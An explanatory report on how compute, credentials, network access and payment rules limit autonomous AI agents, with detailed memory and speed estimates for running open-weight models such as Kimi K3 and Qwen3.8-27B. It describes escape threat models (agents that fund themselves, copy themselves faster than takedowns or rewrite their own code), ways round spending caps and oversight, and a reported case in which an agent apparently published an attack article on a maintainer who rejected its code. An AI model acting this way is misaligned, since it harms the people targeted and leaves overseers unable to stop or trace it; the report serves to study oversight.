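# How computing power, access controls and payment rules limit autonomous AI agents

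## What an AI agent needs in order to run and act on its own

An AI agent is an AI model placed inside a program that lets it take many steps and use tools towards a goal. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can edit a file, test the result, search the web for the cause of an error and try again, sometimes for hours before anyone looks at its work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines agents partly by this ability to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight".

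An agent without oversight still depends on other people's property. It runs on somebody's chips, reaches other computers over somebody's network, uses accounts in somebody's name and usually spends somebody's money. Whoever controls one of these has some power over the agent, but less if the agent can do without it or get it from someone else.

### The model and the harness

Most current agents use a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words.

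By itself, a model only returns text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file stays where it is until another program, called the harness, runs the command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the text the model sees. Claude Code is the harness for the company's model, Claude.

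Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the folder Codex is working in. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times for a single user request. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer.

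Codex does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store the earlier conversation, because the harness sends everything back each time. The harness keeps the record of the task, so a user can switch to a different model partway through, and losing access to one model need not end the task. Some of the record may not carry over. OpenAI encrypts the model's reasoning for its own servers to decrypt, so another company's model would have to work without it.

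Writers use the word "harness" in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is a piece of code. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a broader usage, in which the harness is everything the model needs but does not itself supply. Bengio and colleagues call the additional software "scaffolding". The narrow sense is more useful for judging limits because it separates the software from the chips and accounts it depends on.

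The harness can run on almost any laptop. Anthropic's Claude Code requires 4 GB of memory and an ordinary processor. Users also need an internet connection, a location in a country that Anthropic supports, and either a paid Anthropic account or access through another company such as Amazon. The connection, location and account requirements exist because the model runs elsewhere, usually in a data centre full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work.

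Agents put a particular strain on the memory of those chips. Zhao and Liu (2026) report in *Heterogeneous Computing* that every exchange between model and tools makes the prompt longer, and that a coding agent's prompt can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. They estimated how much memory different kinds of agent would need with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For most of them, a single request could exceed the capacity of a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre accelerators. This explains why the model usually runs in a data centre, but Zhao and Liu also show that other model designs need far less memory, so their estimate doesn't prove that every agent needs one.

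The harness and the model can also run in the same place. Codex users can change the address to which the harness sends its requests, and InfoQ (2026) notes that the model at that address can be an open one running on the user's own hardware. The harness can also run in a data centre, as in Anthropic's "cloud sessions" of Claude Code, which continue after the user closes the laptop. Someone who wants to stop an agent therefore has to know where each part is running.

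### The five needs

An agent that is to run and to act on the world needs five things:

- Weights. The developer normally keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send requests, or else publishes them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model.
- Hardware. The developer or a cloud company normally supplies the accelerators for the model, and the user supplies the ordinary computer for the harness.
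- A network connection. An internet provider, an employer or a cloud company supplies it. An agent with model and harness on one machine can run without a connection, but then it can act only on that machine.
- Credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to use a system. The service issues it to a customer, who passes it to the agent. Some services first carry out a know-your-customer check, which means verifying the customer's identity before opening an account.
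- A way to pay. A person or company normally supplies a card or an account. As *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out, software has no legal status, so an agent cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors it. Digital currency is the main way around a bank account.

Suppliers keep control over some of these needs longer than others. A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. A service can cancel a credential at any time, and a cloud company can stop a rented machine or refuse to renew the rental. Money runs out as the agent spends it, unless someone adds more. For an agent built on an open-weight model, the useful controls are therefore mostly on the four needs other than weights.

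### Following one task: getting a website online

Suppose a person asks an agent on their laptop to build a small website, rent hosting for it and put it online under a new address. According to Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and network services, the agent must obtain an account, a way to pay and an API token from the hosting company. An API token is a credential that lets one program give instructions to another.

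Until recently, a person would have collected these by hand. In April 2026, Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe introduced a way for agents to do it. Stripe, which had a commercial reason to help, reported in June 2026 that agents could now write code independently but still struggled to set up accounts, infrastructure and credentials on their own.

| Step | What happens | Human-controlled resource |
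|---|---|---|
| Starting | A person signs in to Stripe and gives the agent its task | The laptop, the network connection, access to the model and the Stripe account |
| Choosing a service | The agent searches Stripe's catalogue of providers | Nothing new |
| Opening an account | Stripe vouches for the person's identity; Cloudflare opens an account and returns an API token | The person's identity and email address, and their acceptance of Cloudflare's terms |
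| Paying | Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number | The person's payment method, up to a default of $100 a month |
| Going online | The agent registers the address and uploads the site | The new account, which belongs to the person |

Cloudflare says this needs no human steps beyond giving permission and accepting its terms, though the agent also asks for a payment method if Stripe has none on file. The person does almost none of the work, but the system still relies on their identity, money and legal consent. If they close the Stripe account or cancel the token, the agent loses what it was using.

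The same dependence is easier to see when renting a server in the older way. To open an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer enters an email address and contact details, accepts a customer agreement, adds a valid payment method, enters a code received by phone and sometimes solves a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Nearly all of these steps happen only once, so a customer who then gives the agent a credential with broad permissions may not have to do anything more when the agent starts its second or fiftieth server.

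### Who is able to stop the agent

In the website example, a known person can stop everything. With other agents, someone else can, or nobody can. Three situations cover most cases.

A developer-hosted agent uses a model that runs on its developer's own service. The developer holds the weights, can monitor requests as they arrive, and can refuse further requests even if the user objects. Claude Code is an example, even when the harness runs on a customer's laptop.

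An operator-run agent uses an open-weight model on hardware that an identified operator owns or rents. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The operator can shut the agent down, but the model's developer cannot. Because the operator is identified, a cloud company, a court or an injured third party knows whom to contact.

An operatorless agent has no operator who is both able and willing to stop it. The person who started it may have died, lost the means to control it, or refused to stop it. A cloud company may still be able to stop the agent by shutting down the machine it runs on.

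Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, break the path to full independence into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and ending the process or cancelling the credentials stops the agent. At Level 2 the agent pays its own way, which requires

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C_op is its operating cost over the same period, including inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent may be rich and still stop when its host shuts down the machine. At Level 3 it can start copies of itself on other machines, and it persists if new copies appear faster than others remove them:

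λ_spawn > λ_takedown

A Level 4 agent can also rewrite its own methods and code when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues call such agents a near-term possibility and argue that the components already exist, but their evidence on earning is thin. One agent made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the best agents completed about 2.5% of the work on a 2025 test built from freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can earn at the end of 2026.

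Researchers also disagree about how independent an agent can be of the machine it runs on. *VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that most agents sold as autonomous are not really so, because whoever hosts them can override or impersonate them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which considers agents that keep running after their owners die, describes a technical answer called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor where an agent can keep keys that even the person who deployed it cannot extract. A host that cannot read or impersonate the agent can still stop it by switching off the machine, unless it has copies elsewhere.

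Real cases do not always fit one situation. In 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for a widely used Python library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account of the incident, says that nobody else knew who owned the agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and explained that the agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the article without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI.

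Somebody could have turned this agent off at any time, though to outsiders it appeared to have no operator. It became inactive on the code-sharing site GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. If its models were running on their developers' services, those companies could also have cut it off, but each had only part of the evidence for doing so.

### Limits that prevent, slow or trace

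Controls on agents also differ in what they achieve when they work as designed. Some prevent an action. AWS requires a valid payment method before a customer can continue with sign-up, so an agent without one cannot open an account that way. Others slow the action down or make it harder, as a CAPTCHA does for a program that needs three tries to solve it. Others allow the action but make it traceable. When Stripe vouches for a person's identity, the new Cloudflare account is linked to a name, which gives anyone who later investigates the website a first lead.

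The same control can affect agents differently. A payment card requirement stops an agent that has no card but barely delays one whose operator has a card on file, though the charge leaves a record that leads to the operator. Tracing is useful only if it leads to someone who can act, so it works well against an identified operator and poorly against one who has died or who opened the accounts under a false name.

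Stripe's default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so it doesn't cap an agent's total spending. An agent can spend $300 a month across three providers. Stripe lists more than 60 providers, and an agent that bought from 60 of them could in principle spend $6,000 a month without exceeding any limit. To cap the total, a person has to set a smaller limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the total budget.

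Controls can limit an agent even if they only slow it down or raise its costs. Suppose an agent funds itself, earning $10 a day and spending $8. If a control adds $3 to its daily costs, the agent loses $1 a day and stops when its savings run out, unless it finds cheaper services or better-paid work. Similarly, a delay in opening new accounts can be enough to cause an agent's copies to be removed faster than new ones are made. Added costs have much less effect on an agent whose operator is willing to cover its losses.

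## Working out how much hardware a model needs

An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model needs enough memory to load it and enough speed to make the agent useful. Anyone can estimate both from the model's published dimensions and the chip's specifications. Without enough memory, the model normally won't start. Low speed is less of a problem, because an agent that works alone overnight can often be useful even if it writes slowly.

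Estimating the hardware takes four steps: calculating the memory for the weights, the memory for the text the model is working on, the top speed for one user, and the amount of arithmetic.

### Step 1: memory for the weights

Each weight is one parameter of the model, so the memory in bytes is

weight memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many models use 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. At 4 bits, the same model should take 13.5 GB. Actual files are a little larger because they also contain scaling factors and often keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists one such model, Qwen3.6 27B, at 15 GB, so adding about a tenth to the calculated size is a reasonable correction. The same article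 puts the quality loss from 4-bit storage at 1 to 3 points on an index of test results where this model scores 46.

Qwen3.6 27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every token. Most of the largest open-weight models are instead mixture-of-experts models. These divide much of the network into many "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The weights used for a given token are the active parameters. Because the router's choice changes from one token to the next, the machine has to keep all the experts available. Step 1 therefore uses the total number of parameters, while the speed calculations in steps 3 and 4 use the active ones.

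### Step 2: memory for the text so far

A language model relates each new token to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating old work, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer of the network. This store is the KV cache. For ordinary attention, its size is

cache memory = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens × users

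The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are parallel units within a layer that each keep their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (gangmuk, 2025) calculates the memory needed for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, which makes 131,072 bytes per token. At 128,000 tokens, this comes to almost 17 GB for one user, slightly more than the model's weights take up at 16 bits.

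Every user or agent working at the same time needs a separate cache, except that those with the same opening text can share the cache for that text. Zhao and Liu point out that a chip can run out of memory for another request while it still has spare arithmetic capacity and bandwidth.

Newer designs make the cache much smaller. Multi-head latent attention, which *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) traces to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size record. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold or more in cache size, so an estimate has to be based on the particular model's design.

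### Step 3: the speed ceiling for one user

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt and fills the cache, processing many tokens at once. During decode, it writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

For every token it writes, the model needs all its active weights, and the chip has to fetch them from memory again each time. It also has to fetch the user's cache. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read in a second, therefore sets a ceiling:

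tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weight bytes + cache bytes)

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a dense model with 70 billion parameters runs at 8 to 12 tokens a second on an Apple MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip. At 4 bits, each token requires reading about 40 GB from memory. The laptop reads 546 GB a second, so its maximum speed is 546 ÷ 40, or about 14 tokens a second. The reported speed is roughly 60 to 90% of that maximum. Past about 10,000 tokens of context, speed falls by a further 30 to 50%.

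Speculative decoding is a common way to exceed the ceiling. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If one pass produces four tokens, the chip has read the weights once for all four. The formula then limits passes per second, and tokens per second can be a few times higher.

### Step 4: arithmetic

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Attention adds more work as the text grows. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the sum as

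operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

Dividing the number of operations the model needs by the number the chip can do per second gives the time the arithmetic takes. A chip can do arithmetic and read memory at the same time, so the actual time is roughly that of whichever takes longer.

An Nvidia GB300, a data-centre chip, is limited by memory bandwidth when a model writes for one user and by arithmetic when the model reads a long prompt. Epoch AI's figures for a rack of 72 GB300s imply that each chip can perform 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. It must therefore perform almost 1,900 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. A 4-bit model writing for one user performs only about 4, because each parameter takes up half a byte and is used in two operations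 per token. More than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. When the same model reads a 10,000-token prompt, it uses each parameter it fetches for all 10,000 tokens. That requires about 40,000 operations per byte, far more than the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one.

Batching uses the idle capacity during decode. The software writes the next token for many users together, so one reading of the weights serves them all. Epoch AI estimated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Writing 1,000 tokens means reading the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds whether there is one user or hundreds. Each extra user adds only about half a millisecond for reading that user's cache. Batching therefore greatly increases total output, but it doesn't make the model write faster for any one user.

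### A 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop

Take Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits on the same M4 Max laptop, which has up to 128 GB of memory.

The weights take 15 GB. The cache's size depends on the model's design, so suppose the model used ordinary attention with 64 layers and the same head dimensions as Llama 3 8B. The cache would then take 262,144 bytes per token, or 26 GB for a coding agent with 100,000 tokens of context. Together they would take 41 GB, which fits easily in 128 GB of memory but not on a graphics card with 24 GB.

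With a short prompt, the speed ceiling is 546 ÷ 15, or about 36 tokens a second. If the laptop reaches the same share of its ceiling as with the 70-billion-parameter model, it will generate 21 to 32 tokens a second. At 100,000 tokens of context, the ceiling drops to 546 ÷ 41, or about 13 tokens a second, because the chip reads more cache than weights.

Each token takes 54 billion operations, not counting attention. A 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 540 trillion, which would take 27 seconds on a chip that sustains 20 trillion operations a second. An agent faces a similar delay whenever it opens a large new file, though caching means it doesn't have to process old text again.

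### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights in July 2026. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. In all but one of its 93 layers, the router chooses 16 of 896 experts. The model accepts about a million tokens of context.

**Weights.** At 4 bits, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1,400 GB. The file is 1,561 GB, according to a guide to running K3 from Runpod, a company that rents out accelerators. It is larger because only the experts that the router chooses among use 4 bits, while attention and most other parts use 16. Moonshot AI trained the model with 4-bit experts and never released a 16-bit version, so users can't recover quality lost to quantisation by downloading a larger one.

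**Cache.** K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers store a fixed-size record for each request, which takes about 54 MB on each chip when eight chips share the model, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The other 24 layers use compressed attention, whose record grows by about 27 KB per token. Software that splits the model across chips in the usual way must keep a full copy of this growing record on every chip, so a million-token request takes about 27 GB on each of the eight. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a program for running models, calculates that this would rise to about 105 GB if all 93 layers used compressed attention. With ordinary uncompressed attention in every layer, the same request would need over 4 TB, nearly three times as much as the weights.

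**The smallest machine.** Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, so a server with eight has 2,304 GB. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, another widely used program for running models, confirms that one such server is enough, though the model "can barely fit". Once the weights are loaded, each chip has about 93 GB left. Runpod ran K3 on one of these servers with room for 16 simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens. By the figures above, the caches for those requests take about 57 GB per chip, which leaves some space for intermediate results.

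Older chips have less memory, so an operator needs more of them. The table uses the configurations in SGLang's deployment guide, also called *Kimi K3*.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for K3 | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3,072 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB |

Eight B200s fall 25 GB short of holding the weights, and because servers usually contain eight chips, the next step up is sixteen.

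**Speed.** A first estimate of the bytes read per token is 104 billion active parameters at half a byte, or 52 GB. This is far too low, because the parts that K3 uses for every token are mostly the ones that Moonshot AI left at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page by a chip research firm, lists the dimensions needed for a better figure:

- Each expert has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072, or about 33 million, parameters. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers make 48.6 billion active parameters. At 4.25 bits each, including the scaling factors, they take 26 GB.
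- The remaining 55.4 billion active parameters take 111 GB at 16 bits.

K3 therefore reads about 137 GB per token. The same method gives 1,560 GB for the whole model, almost exactly the size of the file, which is good evidence that the breakdown is right.

Eight B300-class chips can together read 64,000 GB a second. At 137 GB per token, the ceiling for one user is about 467 tokens a second. vLLM measured 111 on eight GB300s without speculative decoding, and LMSYS got about 113. The 52 GB estimate would have put the ceiling above 1,200.

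K3 reaches only a quarter of its ceiling, while a laptop can reach well over half of its own. LMSYS found that most of the delay came from starting hundreds of tiny calculations for every token and from chips waiting for each other's results. Its first working version generated 44 tokens a second, and better software alone raised this to 113. Adding hardware helped much less. When vLLM doubled the chips from eight to sixteen, the speed rose from 111 to 118. Speculative decoding raised it to 331 on eight chips and 370 on sixteen.

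**Arithmetic.** K3 performs about 208 billion operations per token on its weights. At a context of 100,000 tokens, attention in the 24 layers with a growing cache adds about 147 billion per token. Reading a 100,000-token prompt takes around 28,000 trillion operations, or a quarter of a second at the peak 4-bit speed of eight B300s. The real time is probably several times longer, because K3 combines its 4-bit weights with 8-bit intermediate numbers and does much of its other work at 16 bits. K3 should still read those 100,000 tokens faster than it can write 1,000, which takes about nine seconds at 111 tokens a second.

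Moonshot AI's launch post, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between them. The recommendation is for serving many users efficiently, and K3 runs on far fewer. The weights fill 68% of the memory on one eight-chip server, while a single copy would fill 8% of the memory on 64 B300s. That leaves much more room for users' caches, although some layouts use part of it to copy parts of the model onto every chip.

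Large batches matter especially for a mixture-of-experts model, because different users' tokens need different experts. Suppose 64 users with short prompts share one server and the router chooses experts at random. Their next 64 tokens will use about 68% of the experts, so the server reads about 1.1 TB in one pass, or 17 GB per token instead of 137 GB. Each user's ceiling drops to about 58 tokens a second, but their combined ceiling rises from 467 to about 3,700. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured the same trade-off on coding-agent work. Each chip handled 7,855 prompt and output tokens a second when users received 30 tokens a second each, but only 2,075 when they received 150.

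A rule that applies only to clusters of 64 or more accelerators would miss an operator who runs K3 for a few agents on a single rented server with 8 accelerators.

A later version of a model may change only part of the estimate. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of K3's successor in early November. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, again lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so the weights should need about as much memory as K3's if Moonshot AI stores them in the same way. The cache may need less memory because vLLM supports a more compact format for the new model.

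### Running a model and training one

Training takes far more hardware than running the finished model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about 6 operations per active parameter, compared with 2 when running the model, because it also works out how to adjust every weight. It also has to store those adjustments. With Adam, a common method for updating weights, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 TB for a model of K3's size. Moonshot AI used a different method, which needs somewhat less memory.

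The largest difference is the number of tokens. An agent that writes 111 tokens a second produces fewer than 10 million a day, whereas developers train large models on many trillions. Training a model like K3 on one trillion tokens would take eight B300s two months even at their peak speed, which they could not sustain. During training, the chips also have to exchange their adjustments to the model constantly, so Zhao and Liu expect the links between chips to limit training more than inference. K3's training also included practice on tasks, and codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that it used 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines in which the model could try things out.

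Modifying a finished model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. LMSYS trained a small set of additional weights for K3 in a 12-hour run, using the same chips to run the model and to train it. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 43% to 77%. Controls on large training clusters may therefore do little to stop people from adapting a model that is already public.

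### Common errors

The most common mistake with mixture-of-experts models is estimating memory from active parameters instead of total parameters. For K3 this gives 52 GB, which suggests one 80 GB H100 would be enough, but the recommended setup has 32. An operator can keep some experts on slower storage and fetch them when needed, as people do when running very large models at home, but the slower storage then limits how fast the model runs.

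Another mistake is to ignore context length, often because someone tested the model with a short question. An agent's prompt keeps growing, so a setup that passes a short test can run out of memory hours into a task or become too slow to be useful. The estimate should use the longest context the agent will reach and the number of agents that will run at once.

Another mistake is to assume that a chip will reach its advertised speed. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and settled on using 65% of peak arithmetic speed, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the formulas predict about 82 tokens a second for K3 on eight chips, which is much closer to the measured speed of 111 than the ceiling of 467 is. Advertised arithmetic speed is an especially poor guide to how fast a model generates text for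 one user. A GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic speed than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, so the ceiling from step 3 is the same for both.

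## Judging what can run on consumer hardware

An advanced model with about 27 billion parameters can run at home on one gaming graphics card or a good laptop. It can do serious coding work, and it generates text fast enough when nobody is waiting for the agent's output. The largest open-weight models, with a trillion parameters or more, need several expensive machines wired together. Otherwise, they run so slowly that one long task takes a week.

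To be useful as an agent at home, a model has to fit in memory, generate text fast enough, and be capable enough to finish long tasks. A demonstration that a model "runs" on a laptop or phone often shows only that it fits in memory.

### Fitting the model into memory

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running a 4-bit version at home from a 17 GB file.

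The cache is small for a model of this size. According to the model card from Qwen, only 16 of the 64 layers use ordinary attention, with 4 KV heads and a head size of 256. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

or 6.6 GB for a coding agent with 100,000 tokens of context. The other 48 layers use linear attention, which adds very little.

The weights and cache together take about 24 GB. That is slightly too much for a 24 GB graphics card, because the software also needs some of the memory, but it fits on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has 32 GB. At the longest context the model accepts without modification, 262,144 tokens, the cache grows to 17 GB and the total to 34 GB. The operator would then have to store the cache in fewer bits or use a machine with more memory.

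The newer Inkling 2 Mini takes a different approach, reusing some of its layers to add computation without adding weights to store. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion parameters, takes up about 20 GB and runs its middle layers three times for every token. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* reports that 12 of the model's 24 layers are repeated, so each token makes 48 layer passes. Thinking Machines Lab lists a Mac with 32 GB of memory as sufficient, or one DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia.

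### Speed and unattended work

Suppose a task takes one million output tokens, including those the model generates while reasoning. At 40 tokens a second, the agent finishes in about 7 hours, so it can run overnight. At 4 tokens a second, it needs almost 3 days, and at 1.7 tokens a second, almost 7 days.

Failed attempts multiply these times. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in three needs three attempts on average, which takes 21 hours at 40 tokens a second and about three weeks at 1.7. A slow machine is therefore most useful with a model that rarely fails.

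Willison got 15 to 30 tokens a second from Qwen3.8-27B on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and on a DGX Spark. At those speeds, a million tokens would take 9 to 19 hours, compared with less than 4 hours at the 74 tokens a second he cites for GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model. He found the local model slow enough that he was unlikely to stop using hosted ones. Multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into the model, raised the speed on the DGX Spark by about 72%.

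How long a model takes to finish a task can depend more on how much it reasons than on how fast it writes. At its default setting, Qwen3.8-27B took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and 87% of the tokens it wrote were reasoning. With reasoning off, it took just over 2 minutes but drew a worse picture. Willison recommends starting with little or no reasoning, but Qwen warns that on tasks with many steps, less reasoning can lead to more failures and retries, so the whole task may take longer. In one of Willison's tests, the model with reasoning on built a working tool for drawing labelled boxes on photographs at the first attempt. The version it built without reasoning put the boxes in the wrong places.

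Inkling 2 Mini should write considerably faster than Qwen3.8-27B. Counting the repeated layers, it uses 5.4 billion weights per token, a fifth as many, so its maximum speed is about five times as high at the same precision and memory bandwidth. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the model on a plane, where it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory and no internet connection. This is impressive for a laptop, but the task was short.

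### Quality on long tasks

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single RTX 5090 matched the frontier, meaning the best models from any company, of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared open-weight models of up to 33 billion parameters with leading hosted models on four benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions
- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions from many subjects
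- the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score
- LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers

OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in December 2024. A Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 just under 8 months later, at the end of July 2025.

Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Three of the four benchmarks also consist of single questions or conversations, which makes the estimate a poor guide to agents that work for hours. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced every model in the comparison.

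*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the same kind of progress up to May 2026 while holding the hardware almost constant. The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. For each of five dates, the author chose the open-weight model with the highest Intelligence Index score among those that had already been released, fit in 128 GB when quantized to 4 bits or a mixture that went as low as 2 bits, and ran at 5 tokens a second or more on the best MacBook Pro of the time.

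| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The index doesn't support that claim, because a model scoring 20 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one scoring 10. The series also breaks the article's rule that the best score can't fall, since Qwen 2.5 72B should have kept its place in March 2025. It also leaves out QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released that month. In Epoch AI's data, which use an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48, almost the same as a smaller gpt-oss model released five months later. Much of the apparent jump between March and October 2025 had therefore probably happened by March.

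The rise from 10 to 47 is too large for these problems to account for, but the scores come from full-precision models on hosted services, and compressed copies on a laptop would do slightly worse. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needs only 15 GB at 4 bits. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 but needs 81 GB even with most of its weights at about 2 bits, and this heavier compression could easily erase its one-point lead. By May 2026, a laptop with 32 GB could run a model about as good as the best one for a laptop with 128 GB.

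Small models have since improved most on the work agents do. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Qwen reports 42.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, up from 13.3% for the Qwen3.6 model released less than four months earlier. Thinking Machines Lab reports 48.2% for Inkling 2 Mini, though the two companies' test conditions may differ. The lab trained most of Inkling's weights at 4 bits, so users who download it lose little or no quality to further compression.

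Qwen also compares Qwen3.8-27B with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading hosted models in spring 2026. Qwen's model scored higher at operating a desktop computer (84.3 to 72.7) and lower at working in a command-line terminal (73.0 to 78.2). The comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a well-known coding test, is unfair to Opus. Qwen reports 61.7 for its own model and 53.4 for Opus, but it corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used the score Anthropic had published for the original test. Two more of Qwen's comparisons with Opus use tests that Qwen built.

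Independent reports are encouraging but few. Willison connected Qwen3.8-27B to a coding harness called Pi and asked how logins worked in a large program of his. The agent read many files and gave what he considered a very solid answer. It then wrote and tested a small conversion program that did exactly what he wanted. He thought the model would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier, which agrees with the long end of Epoch AI's range. A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reported that the same model ran for 24 hours on an RTX 5090, installed software and wrote a spreadsheet application without help, but we can't tell from one success how often such runs fail.

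Small models remain weak at remembering facts. Thinking Machines Lab found that running the layers more times improved reasoning but not scores on knowledge tests, which depend mostly on the total number of parameters. Inkling 2 Mini makes up for this by searching the web and using other tools. Cutting off the network connection may therefore weaken an agent built on a small model more than one built on a large model, though both can still run.

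### Trillion-parameter models at home

Hobbyists and companies have run much larger models by joining several desktop computers. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes connecting four desktops, each with 128 GB of memory, over ordinary network cables. Each machine held part of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters, which AMD had compressed to 375 GB. The cluster generated 8 to 9 tokens a second.

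*Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) describes running Kimi K2 Thinking, also a trillion-parameter model, on four Apple desktops with a total of 1.5 TB of memory. The cluster ran the model at its original 4-bit precision and produced about 25 tokens a second. That speed depended mostly on the connection between the machines. With the standard connection, the cluster produced only 5 tokens a second, because each machine spent so long waiting for data from the others. The faster setup used a feature Apple had just added that lets one Mac read another's memory directly, which cut the delay by 99%.

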